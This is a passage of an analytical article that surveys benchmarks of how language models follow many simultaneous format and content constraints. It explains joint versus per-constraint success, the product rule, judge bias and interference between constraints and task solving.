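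Unlike ManyIFEval, ComplexIF uses different base tasks for each number of constraints, and the constraints may differ in difficulty too. The per-constraint rate is lowest for tasks with a single constraint, at 33.4%, compared with 40.1% for two and 37.6% for three. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. A very hard constraint is more likely to pass this filter alone than alongside two others, so the constraints in three-constraint tasks may be easier. If so, the table understates the effect of adding constraints.

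Turning on reasoning also raised joint success here, from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for the 9B version. GPT-OSS 120B rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. By comparison, moving from the 4B to the 27B version of Qwen3.5 without reasoning added only about seven percentage points. With reasoning on, Qwen's responses grew from about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 5,300 and 6,100.

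Differences in reasoning settings complicate comparisons between models. In their main results, Xu and colleagues ran the Claude and Gemini models with reasoning on and most of the openly available models with it off. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 31.5% over all the tasks.

The rest of ComplexIF covers requirements that programs mostly can't check, such as staying in character as a tour guide. Each of the 1,471 tasks in this part has a rubric of up to 20 yes-or-no criteria. LLM judges grade about 80% of the criteria, and programs grade the others. Models met 90.6% of the criteria on average, but the share of tasks on which they met every criterion fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20. Only 24 tasks had 15 to 20 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on this part, meeting every criterion in 76.5%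 of tasks.

### Why the same count gives different scores

Gemini 3.1 Pro could include thousands of required words in a report, but it met three ComplexIF constraints in less than a third of its responses. Other tests show equally large differences. For AdvancedIF (2025), experts wrote 1,645 dialogues with up to 20 criteria each, and an LLM judge checks whether responses meet them. *Instruction Capacity* reports that GPT-5 (2025) met every criterion in 77.9% of cases.

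The table compares the best joint success rate in each test.

| Test | Number of constraints | Best joint success | Model | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF, format constraints | 3 | 31.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | program |
| StyleMBPP | 6 | 68% | GPT-4o | program |
| ManyIFEval | 10 | 78% | o3-mini, high effort | program |
| ComplexIF, rubrics | 15 to 20 | 51.4% | Claude Opus 4.6 | mostly LLM judges |
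| AdvancedIF | up to 20 | 77.9% | GPT-5 | LLM judge |
| Eliav's rules | 80 | about 0% | all five models | program |
| IFScale, repeated by Arize | 500 | 100% | newer models of 2026 | program |

Some constraints are much harder than others even when they appear alone. In the ManyIFEval tests, GPT-4o always avoided commas or added a title when asked, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time and met constraints on how often a particular character appears 62% of the time. Constraints on counts or length generally had lower success rates than those that require specific text.

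*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports similar differences for seven models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, avoided forbidden keywords in 99.6% of responses but kept the text within a required readability range in only 60.2%. Readability was measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model, did worse on keywords (82.2%) but better on readability (77.4%). A model's rank can therefore depend on which constraints a test includes.

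ComplexIF has especially demanding constraints. The hardest is to write a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31.

The constraints were already hard before Xu and colleagues put them into conversations. On IFBench, which has 300 single-message prompts, seven openly available models scored between 28.3% and 51.0%, with Gemma 4 31B scoring highest. The same models scored roughly half to two thirds as high on ComplexIF.

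Even rules of the same form aren't equally hard to follow under all conditions. *Instruction Capacity* describes a test in which GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, had to replace words in a meaningless text using rules that each gave one word and its replacement. Under the easiest conditions, the model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only about 18 or 19.

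**Task selection.** Harada and colleagues removed constraints that models rarely met and combined only compatible ones, which raises scores. Canaverde and colleagues removed constraints that models meet without being asked, which lowers them. Xu and colleagues kept tasks with at least one success in eight attempts, which excludes impossible tasks but keeps very difficult ones.

The choice of instructions matters because longer lists tend to contain more conflicts. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that growing tension between them was an important reason for the decline in performance. Adding a step that tries to correct the response after the model has written it raised the instruction-following rate by up to seven percentage points with two instructions and up to four with ten.

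*AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions from real applications of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The instructions average 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. According to *Instruction Capacity*, the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and models had the most trouble with tool descriptions and complex structures, such as rules that apply only under certain conditions.

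LLM judges can overlook broken constraints. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints, it rated 65.7% of the responses as meeting all ten, compared with 21.3% when programs checked them. This gap of 44 percentage points was up from 24 at five constraints, so success fell by only 16 points between five and ten constraints according to the judge, but by 36 according to the programs. A response that breaks one of its ten constraints passes if the judge misses that one violation, which may be why the inflation grows with the number of constraints.

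Judges can also be too strict. Canaverde and colleagues tested possible judges on responses that other models had written either to meet a constraint or to break it. The one they chose, GPT-OSS 120B, recognised 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the responses meant to comply. If its errors were independent, a model that always met three constraints would be marked as meeting all three only about 69% of the time. The 88.3% figure may overstate the judge's strictness, because some responses meant to comply may have broken their constraint, and the researchers inspected only a subset by hand.

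Xu and colleagues had three judge models grade the same responses against the ComplexIF rubrics. The average joint success rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. All three ranked the 14 models in nearly the same order, so judges may be more dependable for comparing models than for measuring how often a model succeeds. Some tests, including the one in Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, avoid disagreement between judges by grading only with programs.

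Programs grade consistently, but testing only one wording of each prompt can still overstate a model's ability. Dong and colleagues (2026) gave models several close variants of IFEval prompts and counted a task as solved only if the model succeeded on all of them. *Instruction Capacity* reports that GPT-5, the most stable model, scored 18.3% lower than under normal grading, and the largest drop was 61.8%.

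### Short and long conversations

In ComplexIF, conversations with ten user messages were no harder than those with four. Models met constraints from the first message as often as those added just before the final response. Xu and colleagues conclude that models keep track of the constraints in conversations of this length but struggle to satisfy all of them at once.

Canaverde and colleagues found a clear decline over longer conversations. Their test, SEQUOR, has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, with constraints from real chats, and an LLM judge checks whether each response meets every constraint then in force. They tested ten openly available models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model from March 2026 that performed best. From the first turn to the last, joint success changed as follows:

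| Constraints | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

The last row partly reflects the number of constraints, since those conversations begin with one and end with three. But timing also mattered, because even with all three in force, models did worse when the constraints had been spread over the conversation than when all three had been given at the start.

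When a new constraint replaced the old one, average success returned to about its initial level, even at turn 41, so the conversation's length alone doesn't explain the decline. Success then fell again, often faster than at the beginning. A model late in a conversation can thus follow a constraint it has just received but has trouble continuing to follow it.

Some of the decline may be due to models losing access to the original instruction. When a conversation became too long for a model to process, Canaverde and colleagues removed its earliest part, which could include a constraint from the first turn. This can't be the whole explanation, because success also fell by 27% on average in another set of conversations, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns. In that set, constraints were added and changed at random.

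The two tests also handle earlier responses differently. In ComplexIF, another model has already written them, and the test scores only the final response. In SEQUOR, each model continues from its own responses, so a mistake stays in the conversation and may lead to similar ones. This could contribute to the different results, along with the greater length and the different constraints.

*Instruction Capacity* describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while up to six requirements accumulated. Three models met an average of 81% of the requirements at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the rate by 22.3 percentage points on average, even though it didn't change which responses were valid.

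## Why meeting every constraint is harder than meeting each one

In ManyIFEval, GPT-4o met 85% of individual constraints when a prompt contained ten, but only 21% of its responses met all ten. Much of this difference arises because each added constraint is another chance to fail. The share of responses that meet every constraint can therefore fall steeply even if the constraints don't interfere with each other.

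### The product rule

A model's chance of meeting two constraints is its chance of meeting the first, multiplied by its chance of meeting the second in responses that already meet the first. Further constraints extend the chain in the same way. If failures are independent, a response that meets one constraint is neither more nor less likely to meet another, so the chain reduces to the product of the separate success rates. When all k constraints have the same success rate p,

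joint success = pᵏ

To meet all ten constraints in a prompt 90% of the time, a model must meet each one about 99% of the time (0.9^(1/10)). The table gives the required rate for other prompts.

| Constraints | Rate needed for 50% joint success | Rate needed for 90% joint success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 93.3% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 99.86% | 99.98% |

When failures are rare, halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of constraints a model can meet at the same joint success rate. A model that meets each constraint 98% of the time meets all of 34 constraints about half the time, and at 99% it meets all of 69 about as often. The losses can be added when measured in bits. A success rate of 85% is a loss of 0.23 bits per constraint, so the loss over ten constraints is 2.3 bits, which corresponds to a joint success rate of about 20%.

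Even when failures are related, the success rates for individual constraints limit how often a model can meet all of them. The joint success rate can't exceed the lowest individual rate, and it can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the failure rates. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), a paper on how reliably models recall associations given in a prompt, derives these limits for recalling every item in a set, and they also apply to constraints. For ten constraints at 99% each, the joint rate must lie between 90% and 99%. For ten at 85% each, it could be anything from 0 to 85%, so only a test can show whether it equals the product of the individual rates.

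### ManyIFEval follows the rule closely

For GPT-4o, the rule predicts 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, close to the observed 21%. The table shows the same calculation for other models that Harada and colleagues tested. It also shows the prediction if each constraint were as easy to meet alongside nine others as it is alone.

| Model | Rate for one constraint alone | Rate among ten | Predicted from rate alone | Predicted from rate among ten | Observed joint success |
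|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

The predictions based on per-constraint rates in prompts with ten constraints are all within about six percentage points of the observed results. Rounding accounts for some of the error, since a difference of half a percentage point in the per-constraint rate can change a prediction by about four points.

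Harada and colleagues tested the rule more carefully on six models, multiplying the separate rates for the constraints in each prompt to predict how often a model would meet them all. The predictions were off by an average of two percentage points when each constraint's rate was measured in prompts with ten constraints, and by 34 points when it was measured with that constraint alone.

So joint success falls for two reasons. If GPT-4o had kept its single-constraint rate of 94%, compounding alone would have reduced its joint success to 54%. It fell further, to 21%, because the model met each constraint less often in longer prompts. The share of the fall due to compounding varies between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B both met 95% of constraints given alone, but with ten constraints Claude's joint success was 48% and Qwen's was 2%. Compounding explains most of Claude's fall but less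 than half of Qwen's.

### Twelve constraints and fifteen models

Vasileva built a larger test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, to measure this decline. It was published in August 2026 and covers 15 models and 36 types of constraint, from avoiding a letter to solving a logic puzzle. Each of its 4,083 prompts gives a topic and between one and twelve constraints in random order. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter e, has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs check every constraint. Each constraint's settings come from the same range however many constraints the prompt has, so a required word count, for instance, is always between 40 and 60.

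Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate fell from 70.7% with one constraint to 40.7% with eight and 29.2% with twelve. Joint success fell from 70.7% to 5.7% and then 1.4%. Vasileva fitted these curves for k constraints:

per-constraint rate = 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

joint success rate = e^(−0.376k) + 0.003

Each added constraint therefore lowers the average per-constraint rate by about 8% of its previous value, and joint success by about 31%. Vasileva fitted the first curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

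GPT-5.5 was the strongest model, and its joint success fell below 50% at seven constraints. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six constraints, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

The longest prompts are an unusual selection because a program rejected combinations of constraints with known conflicts, removing about 32% of combinations of four and 98% of combinations of twelve. When Vasileva measured each constraint alone, those in the remaining long prompts were about as difficult on average as those in shorter prompts, but this doesn't show whether they were equally hard to combine.

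Some conflicts involve three constraints, any two of which are compatible. For example, a text can't have exactly 50 words and exactly six sentences with at least ten words each. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, deliberately includes such cases. Vasileva's program catches the 50-word example, but the published list of checks appears to have gaps. It doesn't cover a ban on the letter n combined with the required phrase "This text contains exactly N words", which no response can satisfy. Any impossible prompts that got through would lower the measured rate of joint success, especially for prompts with many constraints.

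Vasileva also tested 444 prompts that were impossible by design, and no model passed any of them. When a prompt banned a letter but required words containing it, models usually included the words and broke the ban.

### Which constraints suffer most

The success rate for constraints on the structure of a text fell by about 7.3% of its single-constraint level with each added constraint, twice the drop for constraints on particular words or letters. The table compares the success rate for a constraint given alone with the average over prompts of all lengths.

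| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| First letters of sentences spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Last word of each sentence begins the next | 86% | 30% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a certain word | 98% | 90% |

A constraint that is easy to meet on its own may be hard to meet alongside others. Models always wrote the required number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but usually failed when there were others.

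Vasileva attributes the differences to how much a model must keep track of while writing. The programs give partial credit, so a 48-word response to a request for 50 words scores about 0.96 but still fails. Performance tended to decline faster on constraints with a large gap between partial credit and full success (the correlation between the gap and the slope of the decline was −0.58). Vasileva interprets a large gap as a sign that models understand a constraint but fail to maintain it.

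A simpler explanation for the large gap between partial credit and full success may be the number of places where a response can fail. "Every word must have between one and eight characters" is really a separate requirement on each word. By the product rule, a model that has a 98% chance of meeting it on each word, independently, succeeds on a whole 50-word text only 36% of the time, while earning almost full partial credit.

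Neither explanation fits the ban on using a certain letter. The ban has one of the largest gaps, but models' success rate on it barely changed, from 47% when it was the only constraint to 45% with eight or more constraints. Most of the genuine violations occurred in the first fifth of the response, which suggests that models didn't gradually lose track of the ban.

### Averages hide unequal models and tasks

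Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent. For 601 pairs of constraints, Vasileva computed φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 1 if a model always meets both constraints or neither, 0 if the outcomes are unrelated, and negative if meeting one tends to go with failing the other. Vasileva computed φ separately for each model and took each pair's median over models. These medians averaged 0.067, and 54% were between −0.05 and 0.05.

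But the product rule greatly underestimates joint success in the pooled results. It predicts that models would meet all eight constraints 0.08% of the time (40.7% to the eighth power), but they did so 5.7% of the time, about 75 times as often. The fitted curves also conflict with the rule. If joint success were the average per-constraint rate raised to the power k, each added constraint would reduce it by a larger proportion than the last, because the per-constraint rate also falls. The observed proportion stays roughly constant.

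Averaging over unequal models explains part of the gap between the observed rate of meeting every constraint and the rate predicted from average performance. Suppose one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 10%. Their average is 50%, which predicts that all eight constraints in a prompt will be met 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). But the first model meets all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸) and the second almost never does, so their average joint success is 22%. Failures therefore look strongly dependent in the pooled results, even though they are independent within each model.

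Vasileva's models differed almost this much. With eight constraints, per-constraint rates ranged from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 80% for GPT-5.5. Applying the rule to each model separately and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of that. This average is far above 0.08%, but observed joint success was still almost four times the 1.5%.

The rule also underestimates how often individual models meet every constraint. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, so the rule predicts that it would meet all six 40% of the time, but it did so at least 50% of the time. For Claude 4.7 Opus with five constraints, the rule predicts 33%, and the actual rate was again at least 50%. Each model's failures must therefore cluster in some responses, leaving more responses with no failures than the rule predicts.

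This clustering can occur even when pairs of constraints are only weakly correlated. Harada and colleagues also tried a beta-binomial model on their data, which assumes that all constraints in a response share the same success rate but that this rate varies between responses. With an average rate of 40.7% and a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, the model predicts that about 0.5% of responses will meet all eight constraints, six times the share expected if failures were independent. Such small correlations have a large combined effect because eight constraints form 28 pairs.

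Vasileva's own comparison with independence is hard to use. The observed rate of meeting every constraint is higher than the rate predicted under independence, by 26 percentage points with one constraint and by about one point with eleven or twelve. But with only one constraint, the two rates should be equal, because there is no other constraint for it to depend on. The calculation apparently used success rates averaged over prompts of all lengths, which are too low for short prompts.

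The gap is smaller in the part of ComplexIF that tests format constraints, partly because its tasks have at most three constraints. On tasks with three, the average per-constraint rate was 37.6%, from which the rule predicts joint success of 5.3%. Applying the rule to each of the 14 models separately raises the prediction to about 6%. The observed rate was 12.5%. Xu and colleagues found that every model did better than the rule predicted, by an average of three percentage points with two constraints and six with three.

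They attribute this to shared task difficulty, meaning that some tasks make all of their constraints harder to meet. Of the 1,168 tasks in that analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and about 4% by all of them. If every task had been equally hard and each attempt independent, fewer than 2% would have gone unsolved.

Averaging over constraints of unequal difficulty makes the rule too optimistic, whereas averaging over models or tasks makes it too pessimistic. For example, if a model meets one constraint 100% of the time and another 70% of the time, the average is 85%. Squaring that average gives 72%, but the product of the two rates is only 70%. ManyIFEval fits the rule well partly because each calculation covers one model and every prompt length uses the same base tasks.

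### Constraints that depend on the same feature

The strongest correlations in Vasileva's test are between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. In one pair, with a φ of 0.50, one constraint sets an exact number of sentences and the other requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word. If the word is "DREAM", the response needs five sentences, so a model that writes a sixth breaks both constraints.

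One constraint is redundant here. Vasileva's program rejects prompts in which the two sentence counts differ, so any response that spells the word correctly also has the required number of sentences. The model therefore meets both constraints exactly as often as it spells the word correctly.

Other pairs overlap without being redundant, such as a requirement for a fixed number of integers with a given sum and a requirement for a certain number of distinct integers (φ = 0.49). When Vasileva grouped all the constraints by the feature they depend on, the average strength of correlation was 0.113 within groups and 0.058 between groups.

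For given success rates on each constraint, positive correlations between constraints make a model more likely to meet all of them. If a model meets each of two constraints half the time, it meets both 25% of the time when failures are independent, and 37.5% of the time when their correlation (φ) is 0.5. A prompt whose constraints all depend on the sentence count should therefore be easier than one with equally hard but unrelated constraints. Vasileva interprets the near absence of negative correlations as proof that no choice of constraints makes a prompt easier, but negative correlations make a prompt harder, so their rarity doesn't show this.

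Refusals and formatting errors can make even unrelated constraints fail together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the solvable prompts that they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Models also had to put their answer between special tags. If the tags were missing, the programs scored the whole response, including any visible reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses, which Vasileva considers the reason its overall joint success rate (39.4%) was so close to its per-constraint rate (42.1%). The gap is also narrower because the per-constraint rate counts every check, which gives long prompts more weight than they have in the joint rate.

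### The line-length rule

In StyleMBPP, a single rule can keep joint success low, because a model can't meet all the rules more often than it meets the one it follows least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always kept to the limit of 79 characters per line when that was the only rule, but did so in just 2% of programs when given all six. It met all six rules in 1% of programs, although its average rate per rule was 80%, which would predict 26% if it met each rule independently at that rate.

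Harada and colleagues do not explain the drop, but another of their rules may help explain it. That rule requires the notice of the MIT License, a standard software licence. In its usual layout, the licence has a line of 78 characters beginning "The above copyright notice". Python marks comments with a # sign, normally followed by a space, which makes the line 80 characters long. A model that copies the licence as comments without changing the line breaks would exceed the 79-character limit by one character.

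Claude's results at each prompt length are consistent with two of the rules conflicting. This explanation assumes that each prompt contains a random selection of rules, that Claude always fails when a prompt includes both conflicting rules, and that it otherwise meets each rule 96% of the time.

| Number of rules | Prompts containing both clashing rules | Predicted joint success | Observed joint success |
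|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 7% | 86% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 71% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 51% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 27% | 29% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Most of Claude's decline on this test could come from one pair of rules that longer prompts are more likely to contain. The fit doesn't show which pair, and the rule requiring a description of each function could also produce long lines. Testing the line limit with each of the other rules in turn would identify the pair. The six rules are compatible, since GPT-4o followed all of them in 68% of its programs.

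### Planning, correction and repeated attempts

Vasileva tried several ways to improve joint success, each on three models. Telling models to plan before writing made little difference. Without the instruction, the per-constraint rate began at 93.0% and kept 94.8% of its value with each added constraint. With the instruction, it began at 90.2% and kept 95.2%. GPT-5.5, which was tested alongside Claude 4.7 Opus in this experiment, fell below 50% joint success at a lower number of constraints when told to plan.

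Asking models to check and revise their response raised the rate of meeting every constraint by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. It helped most where models met individual constraints least often.

Five attempts at each prompt helped more, although this method needs a program that can recognise a successful response. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, at least one of five would succeed with probability

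1 − (1 − p)⁵

A model with a 33% chance of success on every prompt would succeed at least once in five independent responses on 87% of prompts. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with the predicted 51 to 54. Models tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly, even though the five responses were almost always different. The constraints could still be independent of each other, because a model could repeatedly break one constraint without its chances of meeting the others changing.

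Allowing longer outputs clearly helped some models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had a larger token limit, its joint success first dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its limit increased from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that joint success rises when models can reason at length before answering.

The token limits also make the main comparison uneven. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384 tokens, while the other 14 models had a limit of 4,096. Some of the failures Vasileva counted, particularly for models that reason at length, may therefore have occurred because a model ran out of tokens rather than because it couldn't meet the constraints together.

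## Losses that the number of valid responses does not explain

Models meet each constraint less often in longer prompts, and the product rule doesn't explain that part of the decline. The cause could be a shrinking set of valid responses, or it could be interference, where other constraints make a model worse at one requirement or at the base task. Some experiments separate the two by holding the number of valid responses fixed. Others add only constraints that a known successful response already meets.

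### One correct output, however many rules

In *Instruction Capacity* (October 2026), the independent researcher Hennadii Kutomanov objects to tests in which all the constraints apply to the same text. A word limit and a required number of sentences, for example, each restrict how a model can meet the other, so adding constraints makes the writing task harder. If compliance then falls, the results don't show whether the cause is the harder task or a limit on how many instructions the model can follow.

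Kutomanov's own test removes this overlap. A model receives rules such as "lake → stone" and a meaningless text of one-syllable nouns, ten to a line. It must make every replacement and copy everything else unchanged. One prompt has a 20-word text and two rules, "james → hang" and "reign → steal". "James" and "reign" each appear five times, so there are ten replacements to score. Replacement words never occur in the original text, so no rule affects another.

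Each prompt has one correct output, whether it contains one rule or 128. Each added rule requires the model to replace some words it would otherwise copy. For texts of the same length, the valid share of all possible outputs also stays the same. Kutomanov scores each replacement separately, so the score doesn't fall just because more replacements must all be correct.

Kutomanov sent GPT-4o mini 2,958 of these prompts, with up to 256 rules and texts of up to 10,240 words, and scored 642,430 replacements. A statistical model then estimated how each feature of the prompt changed the odds of a correct replacement:

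- **Number of rules:** Each doubling cut the odds by about 35%. For a prompt with 95% accuracy, that would mean a drop to about 92.5%.
- **Position in the list of rules:** The model applied the first eight rules about equally well. For rules 65 to 128, the odds were about 65% lower than for the first rule.
- **Share of words to replace:** Replacing every word, rather than very few, cut the odds by a factor of more than 10,000. With eight rules, the model made nearly all replacements correctly when the text had 64 different words, but only about half when it had just the eight words to replace.
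- **Position in the response:** Beyond the opening stretch, each doubling of the distance from the start cut the odds by a factor of about 14.

Some of these losses have little to do with the rules. In about a third of the prompts, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text, skipping or merging lines or stopping early, and every later replacement counted as a failure. The number of rules did not affect how often this happened for a given length and share of words to replace. Kutomanov suggests that the model keeps its place by matching the words it has just written to the original text, which would be harder when most of those words are replacements.

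Kutomanov reports a capacity of 37 to 38 rules at 95% accuracy, but by the same fitted equations, accuracy on a single replacement would still be close to 100% under the last of 38 rules. The capacity calculation starts from the log-odds of success under the easiest conditions, which could fall by 13.8 before accuracy reached 95%. It then subtracts an amount for every rule in the list until the total reaches 13.8, although each replacement uses only one rule. For a replacement under the last of 38 rules, the log-odds would fall by only about 2.8.

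The easiest conditions are also theoretical, because a short text can't contain 38 different words to replace and still need very few replacements. The capacity is therefore better understood as a way to compare models than as a limit that GPT-4o mini reached.

There is nothing to compare this result with yet. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and Kutomanov sees no reason to assume that other models follow the same pattern. For this model, the test shows that a shrinking set of valid responses is not the only reason more instructions reduce accuracy. It does not show how large the effect of load is in tasks such as story writing, where a new constraint does remove valid responses.

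### Constraints that the model's own answer already meets

In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) give a model a problem and keep the problem only if the model solves it. They then derive five constraints from the successful response, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure, and ask for a solution that meets them. For example, a long solution might lead to the constraint "Write at least 18 full sentences". The model could succeed by repeating its original response.

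Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of these problems that the model still solves:

SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)) over all problems x for which J(M(x)) = 1

M(x) is the model's response to problem x, and C is the set of added constraints. J is 1 if a response solves the problem and 0 if it does not. J ignores C, so the same responses count as successes with or without the constraints.

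Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. The table shows the SustainScore and IFEval scores for six of them.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Questions | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
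| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 91.3% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

All six models scored between 90% and 94% on IFEval, but when format constraints were added to problems they had solved, the share they still solved ranged from 65% to 91%. A model can therefore follow format constraints well and still solve fewer problems when a prompt contains them.

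Some failures were errors in reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then gave the total as 86 instead of 122. In other cases, the model solved the problem but broke a requirement on the output. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to write a function with a given name and include the word "close" in a function or variable name. It added "close" to the required function name when it could have used a variable name, so its code failed even though the logic was correct.

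Qi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model nearly always gives the same response to the same prompt. A model that ignored the added constraints would therefore have tended to succeed again. In the equation for P(x′), the constraints themselves cause no loss, and the shift is negative because the models stopped giving responses that would have worked.

This assumes that the original response meets the constraints. Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 195 matched the response. If the mismatches are spread evenly, about 12% of prompts with five constraints contain at least one that the original response breaks.

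The experiment shows that the constraints did not exclude every response the model could produce. The number of valid responses may still matter, because the constraints exclude many other correct responses and leave fewer options for a model that tries to obey them without seeing its earlier response.

### How much of the loss comes from the constraints

SustainScore can only measure losses, because it starts from problems that the model has solved. If a new wording makes the model fail one problem and solve another it had failed before, only the failure counts. The model will also have solved some of the original problems by luck, and almost any change to the prompt could make it fail them.

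For comparison, Qi and colleagues had a language model reword each mathematics problem until it was as long as the version with constraints, without adding any information. Failures on these longer prompts show how much a model loses through length, rewording and chance.

| Model | Lengthened prompt | Added constraints | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 |
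| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 |

Lengthening the prompts alone lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points, about half of the 10.6 points that the models lost with constraints, though Qi and colleagues call this loss negligible. The remaining 5.2 points are a better estimate of interference from the constraints than the full 10.6. Qi and colleagues do not report the loss from lengthening alone for programming or factual questions, where the losses were larger, or for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's loss of 8.6 points therefore probably overstates the effect of the constraints.

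Scores did not fall in proportion to the number of constraints. Among the 15 smaller models, a single constraint reduced the average score to between 77% (for length) and 85% (for structure), while all five together reduced it to about 73%. In another experiment, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords from their own solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords, after which the score largely levelled off. Each further keyword still excluded some responses, so the number of valid responses alone explains this pattern poorly.

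Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Telling the model to put the correct solution ahead of the constraints raised Llama 3.1 8B from 87.2% to 90.0% but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B. Asking for step-by-step thinking lowered GLM-Z1-32B from 89.9% to 77.9%.

### Does the training method matter?

Qi and colleagues also compared models from the same family that differed in their final training. Some learned from examples of direct answers and others from examples with long written reasoning. A third group went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives the models' SustainScore in mathematics, along with two of the IFEval scores.

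| Family | Direct answers | Long reasoning | Reinforcement learning | IFEval, direct answers | IFEval, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 65.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 53.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.3% | 88.8% | 92.1% | 86.7% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 95.8% | 87.4% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 75.2% | 88.0% | 83.5% | 82.6% |

Reinforcement learning scores highest in every family, and Qi and colleagues suggest that it may make models more robust. But its lead over direct answers is largest in the two families where it coincides with much worse instruction following, and is less than two points in the other two. SustainScore doesn't check whether a response meets the added constraints, so a model can score well by ignoring them.

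The models also started from different sets of solved problems. Without constraints, the 1.5B model with long reasoning solved 61.9% of the problems and the direct-answer version solved 33.1%, so the long-reasoning model's set probably included harder problems. The 8,192-token limit on all responses could also have cut off some of the long reasoning.

### Format rules and arithmetic

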